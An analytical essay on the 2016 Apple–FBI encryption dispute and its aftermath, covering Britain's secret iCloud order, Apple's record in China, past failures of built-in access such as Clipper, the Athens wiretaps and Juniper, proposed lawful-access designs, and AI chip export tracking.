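A company that removes its own ability to help before any order arrives is not disobeying a court, and when an order comes it can truthfully say that it cannot help. One objection is that a company should not benefit from an inability it chose. The U.S. Department of Justice called the burden on Apple the "direct result of Apple's deliberate marketing decision" to build phones that the government could not search even with a warrant, and complained that Apple had advertised this to sell them.

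The objection has some moral merit, because Apple gained the sales while some of the harm fell on crime victims and investigators. It is weaker where the same design also keeps out thieves. Orenstein said a similar argument might be "perfectly defensible as moral precept", but he did not think it created a legal duty. Congress had left manufacturers free to choose their own security features. Lawmakers who want companies to remain able to help can require it by law.

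### The limit of Apple's legal case

The government had quoted a 1928 opinion saying that citizens must help enforce the law with "whatever implements and facilities are convenient and at hand". Orenstein pointed out that the opinion concerned a New York statute that made it a crime to refuse an officer's command to help with an arrest. He wrote that a legislature was "of course free" to pass such a law, but no such law covered Apple.

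Apple's main argument therefore depended on the absence of a statute, so it gives a company no defence once a legislature clearly requires the help. Apple could still have raised free speech and due process against an American statute, but those were its weaker arguments. They would have been no use in Britain, where Parliament passed a law on compelled assistance later in 2016.

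## The argument that every government would ask

Apart from its legal case, Apple argued that if it wrote the software for the FBI, other governments would demand it too, including some with far fewer scruples about whose phones they opened. A new statute would resolve the legal case but not this objection, which concerns what happens after a company complies.

### Where Apple made the argument

Apple hardly used this argument in its appeals to the public. Its letter to customers and the Q&A that followed warned about hackers and about American prosecutors who would cite the case as a precedent, but neither mentioned foreign states. Apple's general counsel, Bruce Sewell, did not mention them either in the *Statement for the Record* he prepared for the House hearing on 1 March 2016. When he warned of "government intrusion on the privacy and safety of its citizens", he meant the US government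 (Sewell, 2016).

In the introduction to its motion of 25 February, reproduced in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*, Apple argued that once it had developed the tool for the United States, it was "only a matter of time before foreign governments demand the same tool". Apple named no government there that had asked. Prosecutors replied that Apple "offers no evidence for this proposition", in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Why Isn’t DOJ Complaining about Apple’s Cooperation with Police States*.

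Representative Ted Poe asked Sewell what a country like China would demand if the United States forced Apple to hand over a key. Sewell told the House Judiciary Committee that no other country had made such a demand yet, but that if Apple lost, it would be "a hot minute" before others did. A moment earlier, he had made the more careful point that Apple wanted to tell every government it would not compromise any customer's security, and that an American order would leave that position "substantially weakened". He asked Congress to help Apple resist other governments, which assumes that they would press Apple whatever happened in California.

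Sewell also said, wrongly, that the United States was the only place having this debate. Apple had already taken part in it in Britain. According to the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill's *Call for Written Evidence* (2015), the British government presented its surveillance bill to Parliament on 4 November 2015, four weeks before the San Bernardino attack. Apple sent in evidence against the bill that December. ITPro's *Apple mauls UK government over online surveillance* quotes Apple's prediction that the law would be "the catalyst for other countries to enact similar laws", and that companies would face "dozens or hundreds" of contradictory ones. Fortune (2015) reported a related complaint, that Britain would make foreign companies break their home countries' laws.

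Apple was already making this argument before anyone asked it to open Farook's phone. In December 2015 it warned that the world would follow Britain's bad example, and by February it was saying the same about the United States.

### What the argument assumes

Apple never set the argument out in full. It needs at least four premises:

1. Other governments would learn that the tool existed.
2. They would have enough legal or market power over Apple to press for it.
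3. Apple could no longer tell them that it was unable to help.
4. Having obeyed one government, Apple could not refuse the others.

In its motion, Apple predicted only that governments would ask. A request does no harm unless Apple gives in to it, so the argument depends mostly on the claims about inability and refusal. It also depends on what would have happened if Apple had not written the software for the FBI. If China would have asked for access and got it anyway, writing the software would not have made Chinese customers any worse off.

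Other governments would certainly have found out about the tool, because Apple published its letter on the day of the order, before an engineer had started work on it. A secret order would probably have come out too. British law forbids a company to reveal a technical capability notice, yet the press reported Apple's within weeks. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, conceded in 2018 that the details of any such access scheme would probably come out.

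Only some governments have the power to force such a demand on Apple. Apple could ignore a small country's demand, or stop selling there, and lose little. It could not do the same with China, which was its second-largest market in 2016 and where its suppliers assembled most iPhones. Britain is a smaller market than China, but its law lets ministers serve notices on companies abroad and require them to act abroad. The worry therefore applies to far fewer countries than "every government" suggests, though China is one of them.

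Building the tool would also have changed Apple's ability to comply less than the argument implies. Apple had said publicly that a small team could write the software within weeks. A finished tool would have saved a foreign government only those few weeks, which is unlikely to decide whether it asks.

Once Apple had built the tool, its existence might have decided what a court or minister could order. Where judges accept Chesney and Vladeck's distinction between using an existing ability and creating a new one, a company that has already built a tool loses its protection against being ordered to use it. British ministers have to consider technical feasibility and cost before they give a notice, and a tool already in use in California would have settled both questions.

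Apple could have obeyed one government and still refused others, so the claim that it couldn't is false if taken literally. Another government would have needed a new signature from Apple for each phone, and Apple could have said no each time. But Apple would have found it harder to give a reason, because it could no longer say that the tool didn't exist. It would have had to tell the Chinese government, which could close Apple's factories, that it trusted American courts and not Chinese ones.

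### Britain's demand for iCloud data

Britain is the best test of all this, because its government did make a demand and much of the story is now public.

Parliament passed the surveillance bill in 2016 as the Investigatory Powers Act. Section 253 lets the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and security, give a company a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group that is suing over the power, describes these notices as secret orders to change a service so that the government can use its surveillance powers on it. A notice requires the company to maintain the ability to produce data, but investigators need separate authority to obtain anyone's data.

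On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice from the UK government. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, the optional iCloud setting for which Apple holds no keys. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the press understood the notice to cover users anywhere in the world.

Later that month Apple began withdrawing the setting from British customers, but not from customers elsewhere. Martin concludes that this amounted to compliance. That is fair as far as British customers go, because Apple can read most of their iCloud data once the setting is off. But if the notice covered the whole world, withdrawing the setting in one country met only part of it. Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance.

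The American government then took Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said the demand gave her "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. President Trump called the demand "something that you hear about with China", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Five members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to oppose a secret hearing. In July 2025 a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down", and on 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

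She said that the agreement protected the data of "American citizens" and did not mention anyone else's. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the Home Office issued a new order covering only British users' data. Two senior British figures told the paper that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. *Britain didn't drop its Apple backdoor* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first demand "collapsed last year under US pressure" and then returned in this narrower form. Privacy International points out that outsiders do not know who counts as a British user. The term could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

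The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October 2025 because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The Home Secretary argued that even confirming that a notice existed would damage national security. Three judges rejected that argument on 19 November 2026. In their judgment, they reviewed the public statements from Washington and the newspaper reports that cited British officials (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). According to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), they said that "anyone with even a passing interest" knew about the order. They stated publicly that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice".

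The Home Secretary's evidence for secrecy was thin. As Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes, she had lost an earlier argument in April 2025, when the tribunal made public that Apple was suing her. At the 2026 hearing, she could not produce an assessment showing that the disclosure had done any harm.

Secrecy had also meant that Apple needed Britain's permission to tell legislators in its own country what Britain had ordered it to do. In a letter to the tribunal quoted by Carmichael and colleagues, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson said that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president about the dispute but had forbidden it to give Congress the details.

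The November judgment did not decide whether the notice is lawful. Apple's claim and a separate one by Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals should come to a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The notice's terms are still secret, apart from a government spokesperson's remark to Martin that it "simply requires" Apple to "maintain the ability" to help investigators. The word "maintain" understates the demand, because Apple had by then offered Advanced Data Protection in Britain for about two years and no longer had that ability for customers who had switched it on.

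The full hearing may also never take place. The tribunal has pointed out that the government can withdraw or settle if it does not want to argue in public.

### Whether an American precedent was needed

Britain demanded access to encrypted data even though Apple never wrote the software the FBI wanted in 2016. The British government had published the bill containing the power to make that demand before the San Bernardino attack, so ministers' interest in such access did not come from seeing Apple obey an American court.

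This weakens the argument as Apple's lawyers made it. They presented foreign demands as a consequence of building the tool, which implied that refusing the FBI would prevent them. Apple refused, and Britain served it with a notice anyway. Apple's inability to read the data seems to have provoked the notice, and it is a weak defence in Britain because the law there allows the government to order a company to restore that ability.

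Apple's claim has held up well, though, as a forecast of what governments want. The Justice Department's complaint that there was no evidence for it looked reasonable in March 2016 but would look foolish now. Sewell's more careful version also holds up, because it concerned Apple's bargaining position. When Britain asked, Apple could still say, and did say, that it had never built a way in for anyone.

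It is hard to tell how much that helped. The British demand was for data stored on Apple's servers, which software for guessing a phone's passcode could not have retrieved. The notice therefore shows that a government will ask without a precedent, but not how Apple would have fared if a finished tool of the right kind had existed.

Apple got its best protection from Washington. Sewell had warned that this protection would be weaker if the United States had itself forced Apple to compromise, since other governments could then accuse the United States of hypocrisy. He may have been right, but the risk of seeming hypocritical did little to restrain Trump in 2025. In February 2016 he had called for a boycott of Apple until it helped the FBI, and nine years later he compared Britain to China for wanting something similar. An American court order in force at the time would have made the comparison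 more embarrassing, but it might not have stopped him from making it.

The protection's limits matter more for the argument than its strength. The United States objected on behalf of Americans, and its objection faded when Britain confined the order to British users. If that becomes the usual settlement, each government with enough power will get access to its own residents' data, and other countries won't object as long as their own citizens are exempt. Apple would then face a separate demand from the government of each large market, which is close to what it told Parliament in 2015 to expect.

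Apple's other prediction in 2015, that Britain's law would be a catalyst for similar laws elsewhere, also has some support. Australia passed a similar law in December 2018 and even used the British name for its orders, technical capability notices, although it barred any that would create a "systemic weakness". Privacy International makes the same prediction about the Apple notice, that it "emboldens other states". It is difficult to prove that Australia was imitating Britain, because Australian police had the same problem with locked phones as British and American police, and might have asked for the same powers if Britain had done nothing. A foreign example probably affects the wording and timing of such laws more than whether a country wants one. No other country is publicly known to have made Apple withdraw Advanced Data Protection, but a similar order elsewhere might well be secret.

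### Concessions and refusals in China

Besides complaining about missing evidence, the Justice Department questioned in March 2016 whether Apple was resisting foreign governments at all. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2016), it said that China had asked Apple for information about more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015, and that Apple had produced data 74 percent of the time. It added that Apple appeared to have made "special accommodations" by moving Chinese users' data to government servers and installing a different Wi-Fi protocol in Chinese iPhones.

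The figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. Silicon UK's *Apple Reveals Data Centre Requests From Chinese Government* reports over 9,000 requests from the United States in the same months. China had about four times as many people, so American authorities were asking roughly nine times as often per head. Apple's transparency reports also describe most requests about devices as police trying to trace lost or stolen ones. In all these cases Apple handed over records it already had, as it had done for the FBI with Farook's iCloud backup. Doing that for China while declining to write new software for the United States isn't inconsistent.

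The point about storage is more serious. Sewell confirmed to the House Judiciary Committee that Apple had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to China in 2014. He said that this affected only people who had registered with a Chinese address, and that films and music loaded faster from nearby servers. Pierson reported in *While it defies U.S. government, Apple abides by China's orders* that a state-owned operator ran the servers. When Representative Tom Marino asked whether the Chinese government had access to the cloud there, Sewell replied that the Chinese "undoubtedly" could access "their own cloud". He then struggled to explain what "cloud" meant, and Marino did not press him.

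Apple gave its considered answer in a declaration by Craig Federighi, its head of software, filed on 15 March. Techdirt's *Apple's VP Of Software Engineering* (2016) quotes him as saying that Apple "uses the same security protocols everywhere in the world" and had never made user data "more technologically accessible to any country's government". To support his claim, Techdirt pointed to reports that the Chinese government had tried to intercept iCloud traffic, which it would hardly have needed to do if Apple had given it a way in.

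Federighi's answer depends on the word "technologically". Data stored in Beijing can be encrypted as well as data stored in California and still be much easier for the Chinese government to get, because the people who store it there have to obey Chinese law.

Apple conceded more in February 2018, when it handed operation of mainland customers' iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by a provincial government, to comply with a new Chinese law. It also began to keep the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Until then, Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get the contents of an account. Apple said that it still controlled the keys and had built no backdoor. But the keys, staff and servers were now all in China and subject to orders from Chinese courts and ministries.

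In April 2016, according to Reuters, Sewell told another House committee that Apple had also refused Chinese authorities, who had asked for its source code within the previous two years. At the same hearing, an Indiana police captain, Charles Cohen, had repeated the suggestion that Apple quietly cooperated with Beijing. When Representative Anna Eshoo pressed him for a source, he could cite only news reports.

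Source code would have let Chinese engineers search iOS for weaknesses, though not run an altered version on anyone's iPhone without Apple's signing key.

The disclosure raises doubts about two answers Sewell had given seven weeks earlier, on 1 March. He had told Poe that no other country had made "demands like that", and Representative Issa that "we've never been asked for our source code". Both answers can be defended, because source code isn't an unlocking tool and Issa's question was about American agencies. But Poe had asked specifically about China, and Sewell chose not to mention the one Chinese demand that would have provided some evidence for Apple's argument. Perhaps Apple didn't want to annoy the Chinese government, which would itself be a sign of China's power over the company.

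Apple's record in China therefore contradicts the idea that it cannot refuse one request after granting another. It agreed to local storage and a Wi-Fi standard but withheld its source code. Apple has mostly decided by the kind of help a government wants, not by which government is asking. It usually surrenders data it holds if local law requires it, but it has resisted giving up source code or writing software to defeat its own protections.

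That record is also the best support for Apple's refusal to build the FBI's tool. Apple could decline to create the tool, but once it existed, it would have been among the things Apple already has, which the company tends to give up in China. The U.S. Department of Justice cited China to show that Apple's principles were negotiable. If they were, that was a good reason not to make Apple write software that Beijing would want.

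### The photo-scanning plan

Five years after San Bernardino, Apple was on the other side of the argument. In August 2021, without an order from any government, it announced a plan to detect images of child sexual abuse on its customers' iPhones. Before a photo went to iCloud, the phone would compute a digital fingerprint of it and compare that with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could review the matching pictures and would report confirmed abuse images to an American child-protection centre.

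Security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected that a government could make Apple add other pictures to the list, such as political cartoons or photographs of a protest. Apple had made this argument itself in 2016 but now rejected it. In a published Q&A, it promised that "Apple will refuse any such demands" and said it had refused demands to weaken its customers' privacy before.

Apple had also designed safeguards. Each fingerprint on the list would have to come from child-safety organisations in at least two countries, so that no single government could add an image of its own. Apple would use the same list everywhere.

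Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022, on the day it announced Advanced Data Protection. A child-safety group, the Heat Initiative, later asked Apple to explain the decision. Erik Neuenschwander, who in 2016 had estimated how much work it would take to build the software the FBI wanted, replied in August 2023 in a letter that *Wired* published. He wrote that scanning stored photos could start "a slippery slope of unintended consequences", because searching for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

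Apple had never switched the scanner on, so no foreign demand had tested its promise to refuse in those two years. Apple had changed its mind about how much such a promise was worth. The reaction from its customers and experts may also have led it back to its earlier principle.

The argument is stronger against the scanner than it was against the FBI's software. The FBI needed a seized phone and a file that Apple had signed for that phone alone. The scanner would have stayed in place on a huge number of phones, searching people whom nobody suspected of anything, and a government could have redirected it by changing a list. The rule about two countries would have made that harder to do in secret, but a large country could still have passed a law telling Apple to drop the rule.

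## The argument that the tool would become a target

Apple also predicted that somebody would steal the tool. In its Q&A for customers, Apple compared the software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks and said that hackers would attack it relentlessly. In its motion to the court, Apple called the process "an avenue for criminals and foreign agents to access millions of iPhones", according to Associated Press' *Apple asks judge to vacate order on locked iPhone* (2016). It added that thieves had recently stolen the records of tens of millions of people from the US government's own personnel office.

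The risk of theft is a reason to refuse the order only if the software is easy to copy or adapt to other phones, Apple cannot guard it forever, and a theft would harm many users. The likely harm must also outweigh the help the tool would give investigators. Apple argued hard that the tool was reusable and impossible to guard, but said much less about how to weigh the harm against the benefit.

### Copying the tool

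In its reply brief of 15 March, Apple (2016) cited its engineer Neuenschwander to explain why a tool for one phone would soon work on others. All phones of a given model get the same iOS, and Apple ties a copy to a particular phone only during installation. Neuenschwander thought that Apple, or a malicious person "with sufficient access", could probably adapt the FBI's software to a second phone of the same model in "only minutes".

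That last condition is demanding, because sufficient access includes the ability to get Apple's signature. The U.S. government (2016) had argued five days earlier that, without a new signature, the software "simply disarms a booby trap affixed to one door".

Sewell warned the House Judiciary Committee that the government wanted the tool on a hard drive, which someone could steal. Susan Landau, a cybersecurity professor, testified against the FBI's request but sided with the government on this point, replying that a stolen disk was not the danger because it would be tied to a particular phone. She was worried about how Apple would handle the next few hundred phones.

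### The signing key Apple already guards

Apple was already protecting something much more dangerous than the software the FBI wanted. The U.S. government pointed out that the company kept both the iOS source code and its signing key secret, and called them "the keys to the kingdom". It concluded, "If Apple can guard them, it can guard this."

A thief who stole only the FBI's tool could not use it to open any other phone. That would require Apple's signing key and source code, and a thief who had both would not need the tool. The order therefore did not create another secret whose theft would endanger every iPhone.

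Apple never fully answered this. Sewell told the House Judiciary Committee that Apple would keep its customers' passcodes in a box if it could guarantee the box was safe from thieves, but that no such box existed. But Apple does keep its signing key somewhere, and every iPhone user relies on that place being safe enough. Comey told the committee that nothing was certain, but that he thought Apple's people were "pros".

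Later events partly supported each side. In February 2018, someone publicly posted the source code of iBoot, the program that starts an iPhone, on GitHub. The code came from iOS 9, the version on Farook's phone. Motherboard reported that an Apple employee had taken it in 2016, the same year the government cited the source code as proof that Apple could keep secrets. But there is no public sign that Apple has ever lost its signing key.

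The difference probably comes from how people use the two secrets. Many engineers have access to source code because they have to read it to do their jobs. A signing key can stay inside a locked-down device that uses it without revealing it. The FBI's tool would have been somewhere in between, since the engineers who worked on it would have known how to build it again.

Governments lose secrets of this kind too. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. The following May, other hackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. This is good evidence that a capable organisation can fail to guard a tool, but much weaker evidence about the harm Apple's tool would have done, because the stolen tool worked over a network against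 any Windows computer that lacked a recent update and didn't need anyone's digital signature.

### Rare signing and routine signing

Landau had a better reply to the signing-key objection. She told the House Judiciary Committee that companies sign new system software occasionally, in "a whole ritual" involving very senior people. If police sent in phones every day, the company would develop a routine, with a web page for requests and a junior employee to supervise it. A foreign government or a criminal gang could then pose as the police and ask Apple to open the phone it wanted, without having to steal anything.

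On this view, the order leaves the key as secret as before but makes it easier to misuse. The number of locked phones suggests that Landau was right to expect unlocking them to become routine. Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, told the committee that his office had 205 locked iPhones, up from 111 in November 2015, an increase of about one every working day. He said prosecutors in Houston had been locked out of more than 100 iPhones the year before, those in Connecticut out of 46, and those in Chicago out of 36 since January. The total for the four places was almost 400. The tool might not have opened all of these phones, but Apple would still have had to deal with the requests.

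Landau's account of signing omits that Apple already signs software routinely. Its servers sign a fresh copy each time a customer installs an update, and nobody senior approves each signature. Automating this is safe because the software is the ordinary iOS that everyone gets, so tricking the server into signing a copy gains an attacker nothing. With the FBI's tool, one mistaken signature could open somebody's phone. The risk therefore comes from signing a dangerous program often, not from frequent signing alone.

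There is also evidence that fake requests work. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in 2021. The hackers had posed as police officers, as Landau had described. Apple's staff were handling many similar requests at the time and had little reason to treat these differently.

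A court order to open a phone is harder to fake than an emergency request for an address, and Apple could have made faking one much harder still by insisting on having the phone in its own building, as Vance assumed it would. A forger would then have had to steal the victim's phone and send it to Apple. Pym's order allowed that arrangement but did not require it.

Vance also pointed out that before iOS 8, Apple had for years extracted data from locked phones for the police while telling customers that its system was secure. Nobody has publicly shown that criminals stole or misused that method. This is the closest precedent for what the FBI wanted, and it favours the government. However, a few years without a known theft do not prove that one would never happen, and phones now hold more valuable data.

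### How much harm a theft would do

The U.S. government noted that many of the cybercrimes Apple cited were break-ins over a network, where a thief can take millions of records at once. Nobody could have used the signed software that way, because a thief would also have needed each victim's phone.

The likely victims were people an attacker had reason to single out. Landau gave the examples of a traveller who hands over a phone at customs and someone who must leave one outside a confidential meeting for a few hours. She was especially concerned about phones that people use to log in to other systems. A spy who opened the phone of a power plant technician might get into the plant's systems. That kind of harm can be serious even if it happens to only a few people.

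Vance asked Apple for numbers. "Don't tell us just millions of phones might be affected", he said, and he contrasted a risk he called speculative with victims whose cases were already stalled. One was Brittney Mills, a pregnant woman who was shot dead at her door in Baton Rouge. Her family believed the diary on her locked phone might help identify the killer.

Apple had no figure to give him and probably could not have calculated one. Prosecutors also lacked the figure they needed, which was the number of cases that a phone would have solved. They had counted only locked phones. Investigators found nothing useful on Farook's phone but a good deal on the Pensacola gunman's phones. The harm may outweigh the benefit, but neither side showed that it did for this order.

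### Four failures of built-in access

Apple's supporters often point to earlier systems that gave governments access and then went wrong. They went wrong in quite different ways.

The Clipper chip was a 1993 US government design for encrypting phone calls and data. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that each call began with an extra block of data containing a copy of the key for that call. The copy was encrypted with a key the government could obtain, so agents with a wiretap could unscramble the call. Officials planned to split these keys between two agencies so that neither could listen alone.

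In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a way to keep the government from decrypting calls made with the chips. The chips exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field when they set up a call. The receiving chip checked the block with only a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could feed random blocks to a chip until one passed, which took about 40 minutes on average on Blaze's equipment. The chip then encrypted the call as usual, but the government could not recover the key from the random block.

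Steven Bellovin, posting online as smb (1994), noted in his summary, *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, that Blaze had used a prototype card, so the timings might differ on other equipment. He thought it mattered less that two altered devices could evade the government when talking to each other than that one could do so when calling an unaltered device. NIST (1994) replied that the "basic design objective" had been met. That was true for users who followed the rules, but criminals had the most reason to break them.

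Clipper is a poor example of the danger Apple described. The access system failed because Blaze's method locked the government out. The method did not let anybody listen to a stranger's calls, and nobody stole the government's keys. Clipper does show that expert designers working in secret can make a mistake in an access system that one outsider then finds. But Apple's tool would have been much simpler, and would not have had to work between two uncooperative strangers.

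The Greek case is closer to Apple's fear. In 2004 intruders put hidden software into telephone exchanges that Ericsson had supplied to Vodafone Greece. The exchanges had lawful wiretapping functions that Vodafone was not using. The intruders' software switched these on and sent copies of calls to prepaid mobile phones. Their targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and about a hundred other people, many of them senior officials. The tapping went on for months, until a fault with text messages led engineers to the software in early 2005.

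*The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the operation and explains that Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing wiretaps, which would have kept a record of them. Vodafone's equipment could tap calls, but the company had no means of noticing when somebody did. Ericsson had already built this capability into the working exchanges, and intruders took it over. They still had to know the exchanges extremely well, and a determined group might have written its own tapping code if none had been there. Apple's tool, by contrast, would not have already been on customers' phones for an intruder to switch on.

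At Juniper Networks, the intruders changed the product before it reached customers. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its firewalls. One change added a secret password, disguised as debugging code, that let anyone who knew it log in. Another affected the random numbers the firewalls used to make encryption keys. Juniper was using Dual EC, a random number generator that many cryptographers suspected the National Security Agency had designed with a hidden weakness. Anyone who knew a secret number related to one of its constants could predict its output.

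Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that intruders had replaced that constant in 2012. Whoever chose the new one could probably decrypt traffic that customers thought was private. The intruders had in effect taken over an existing back door. Reuters reported in 2020 that Juniper had told members of Congress that another national government was responsible.

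The Juniper breach gives the government less reason to rely on the signing key. The intruders changed Juniper's code before the company released it, and customers installed it because it came from Juniper, so the intruders did not need to steal a key. An intruder who got that far inside Apple could do the same, however well Apple guarded its key. But that danger exists whether or not Apple helps the FBI. The password added to Juniper's code shows that intruders with this kind of access can create a new backdoor as well as reuse an existing one.

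The most recent case involves the wiretap systems of American telephone companies. Landau told the House Judiciary Committee in 2016 that CALEA, the law behind those systems, was "a security nightmare". In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several carriers and might have reached the carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information covered by law enforcement requests. The hackers had also stolen many customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

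Information about wiretaps is valuable to a spy agency because it can reveal which of its agents the FBI is watching. But much of the damage had little to do with CALEA. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes, and the hackers often got in through known but unpatched router flaws. Salt Typhoon is strong evidence that a standing capability on a large network will attract a foreign government. It is much weaker evidence that a program Apple could keep off any network and delete would do the same. The hack also led American cybersecurity officials to recommend encrypted calls and messages to the public in December 2024, eight years after the FBI had gone to court against Apple.

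### The search for safer access

Cryptographers had made the general case against built-in access before the San Bernardino attack. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined proposals to guarantee the police access to encrypted data. In a shorter magazine version with the same title, Neumann recalls that law enforcement had asked for similar access twenty years earlier and then found other ways to get far more data than before.

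The paper made three main technical objections. Guaranteed access would stop engineers from using some of their best protections, such as systems that delete each key after use so that a later thief cannot read old messages. It would also make software more complicated, which would probably introduce unexpected, hard-to-detect flaws, according to the paper as quoted in ESJ's *Experts Say Government Surveillance Backdoors Actually Make Things Worse* (2015). Finally, it would put the means of reading everyone's data in a few places, which attackers would target.

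These objections are convincing against a law covering all phones and messages, which was the paper's subject, but they apply only partly to Pym's order. The FBI's tool would not have changed the encryption or software on other iPhones, so those phones would not have lost protections or become more complex. The worry about concentration would have applied if Apple had kept the tool and used it on hundreds of phones.

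The paper also called on governments to be specific. It listed questions for policymakers to ask about any scheme and said they should want a "concrete technical proposal", in a passage quoted by Statewatch's *Keys Under Doormats*. A few engineers tried to provide one.

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a system called Clear, which *Wired* described in April 2018. Each phone would encrypt its own passcode with a public key from the manufacturer and store the result. The manufacturer would keep the matching private key in a vault. Police with a warrant would make the phone display the encrypted passcode. They would send it to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and send back the passcode. The phone would then permanently lock itself so that nobody could change its contents or keep using it. This would preserve evidence and stop the police from secretly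 opening a phone and returning it to its owner.

Ozzie argued that manufacturers could protect the vault because they already protected their signing keys. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University cryptographer who also co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, replied that the vault's key would have to be used far more often, and that many manufacturers were less careful than Apple. This is the same disagreement as in 2016. Landau's point about routine is stronger here because the vault would serve every police force in the country.

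Eran Tromer, another cryptographer, found a different kind of flaw. A criminal could copy the encrypted passcode from a victim's phone onto a doctored one and let the police seize the doctored phone. The police would get a valid warrant and ask the manufacturer to decrypt the passcode. When the police typed it in, the doctored phone would send it by radio to the criminal, who could then open the victim's phone. A designer might be able to fix this flaw, but Clipper had also looked sound until an outsider examined it.

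In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, tried to design a system that did not depend on a single valuable key. Each phone would store its passcode in hardware that could be read only by someone physically connected to it. That person would need a secret specific to that phone, held by the manufacturer, and would have to keep the phone for a set period, such as 72 hours, before it released the passcode. Stealing the manufacturer's secrets would not let anyone search phones remotely, and the waiting period would prevent a border guard from searching one during a brief stop.

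Savage's design deals with mass theft better than Ozzie's. The waiting period gives less protection to someone whose phone is stolen or who is in prison, because the thief or the police can wait. The manufacturer would still have to guard a secret for every phone it sold, and would need a way to tell real requests from forged ones. The design also requires new hardware, so it would not have helped unlock the 205 iPhones in Manhattan.

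In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, tried to find common ground rather than propose a design. Its members included Landau and Jim Baker, who had been the FBI's top lawyer during the San Bernardino case. The group's paper, *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward*, set aside encrypted calls and messages in transit, where the group saw no promising approach, and suggested concentrating on data stored on phones that police had seized. It said any scheme should work only on a particular phone, require proper authorisation and leave a record for auditors to check.

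The group did not endorse any scheme or say a safe one was possible. Critics could fairly say that principles are easier to set than to put into practice, since Clipper had also required legal authority and divided control of its keys. Baker himself went further the next month, writing that law enforcement should embrace strong encryption because of the danger from foreign hackers.

Ozzie and Savage both wanted to change every new phone, whereas the 2016 order would have changed only Farook's. Their designs offered better rules for handling hundreds of requests, but would have built a permanent means of access into every new phone. Apple's objection that software for one phone would become a tool for many applies even more clearly to hardware meant for every phone.

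### AI and the chance of a theft

AI models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026, which seems to support Apple's claim that nobody can guard such a tool forever. An intruder has more ways into the company, and a flaw that might once have stayed hidden for years may now be found in days.

How much AI-assisted hacking increases the risk of theft depends mostly on how long the tool exists. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of theft is 2 percent a year and that AI raises it to 5 percent. Over ten years, the risk would rise from about 18 percent to 40 percent. For a tool that Apple deletes after a month, it would rise from roughly one in 600 to one in 240. Better hacking therefore greatly strengthens the argument against a standing capability, but only slightly strengthens the argument against truly one-off assistance.

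Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the direction of the change is uncertain in the long run. A company as rich as Apple is better placed than most to do this. For the next few years, though, attackers probably gain more from old systems that are hard to update, such as the telephone networks that Salt Typhoon entered.

AI also makes the tool less attractive to steal. An intruder who can use AI to find a new flaw in an iPhone doesn't need Apple's software. The FBI didn't need it either once it had bought a method from an outside firm. A model that helps a thief break into Apple also puts the signing key at risk, whether or not the FBI's tool exists. The weakest point may still be the employee who handles requests, because AI makes it easy to forge a convincing letter from a police department, and a software update can't fix that.

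## What chipmakers are asked to support

AI chips are processors that do the huge amounts of arithmetic behind AI models, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Most of the advanced ones come from NVIDIA, an American company. The US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022, but smugglers still get many of them there. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

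Officials have trouble following a chip once it leaves the factory, because it may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. They can visit data centres, but smugglers can fool the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which real servers went to China while inspectors saw dummy copies with the right serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm.

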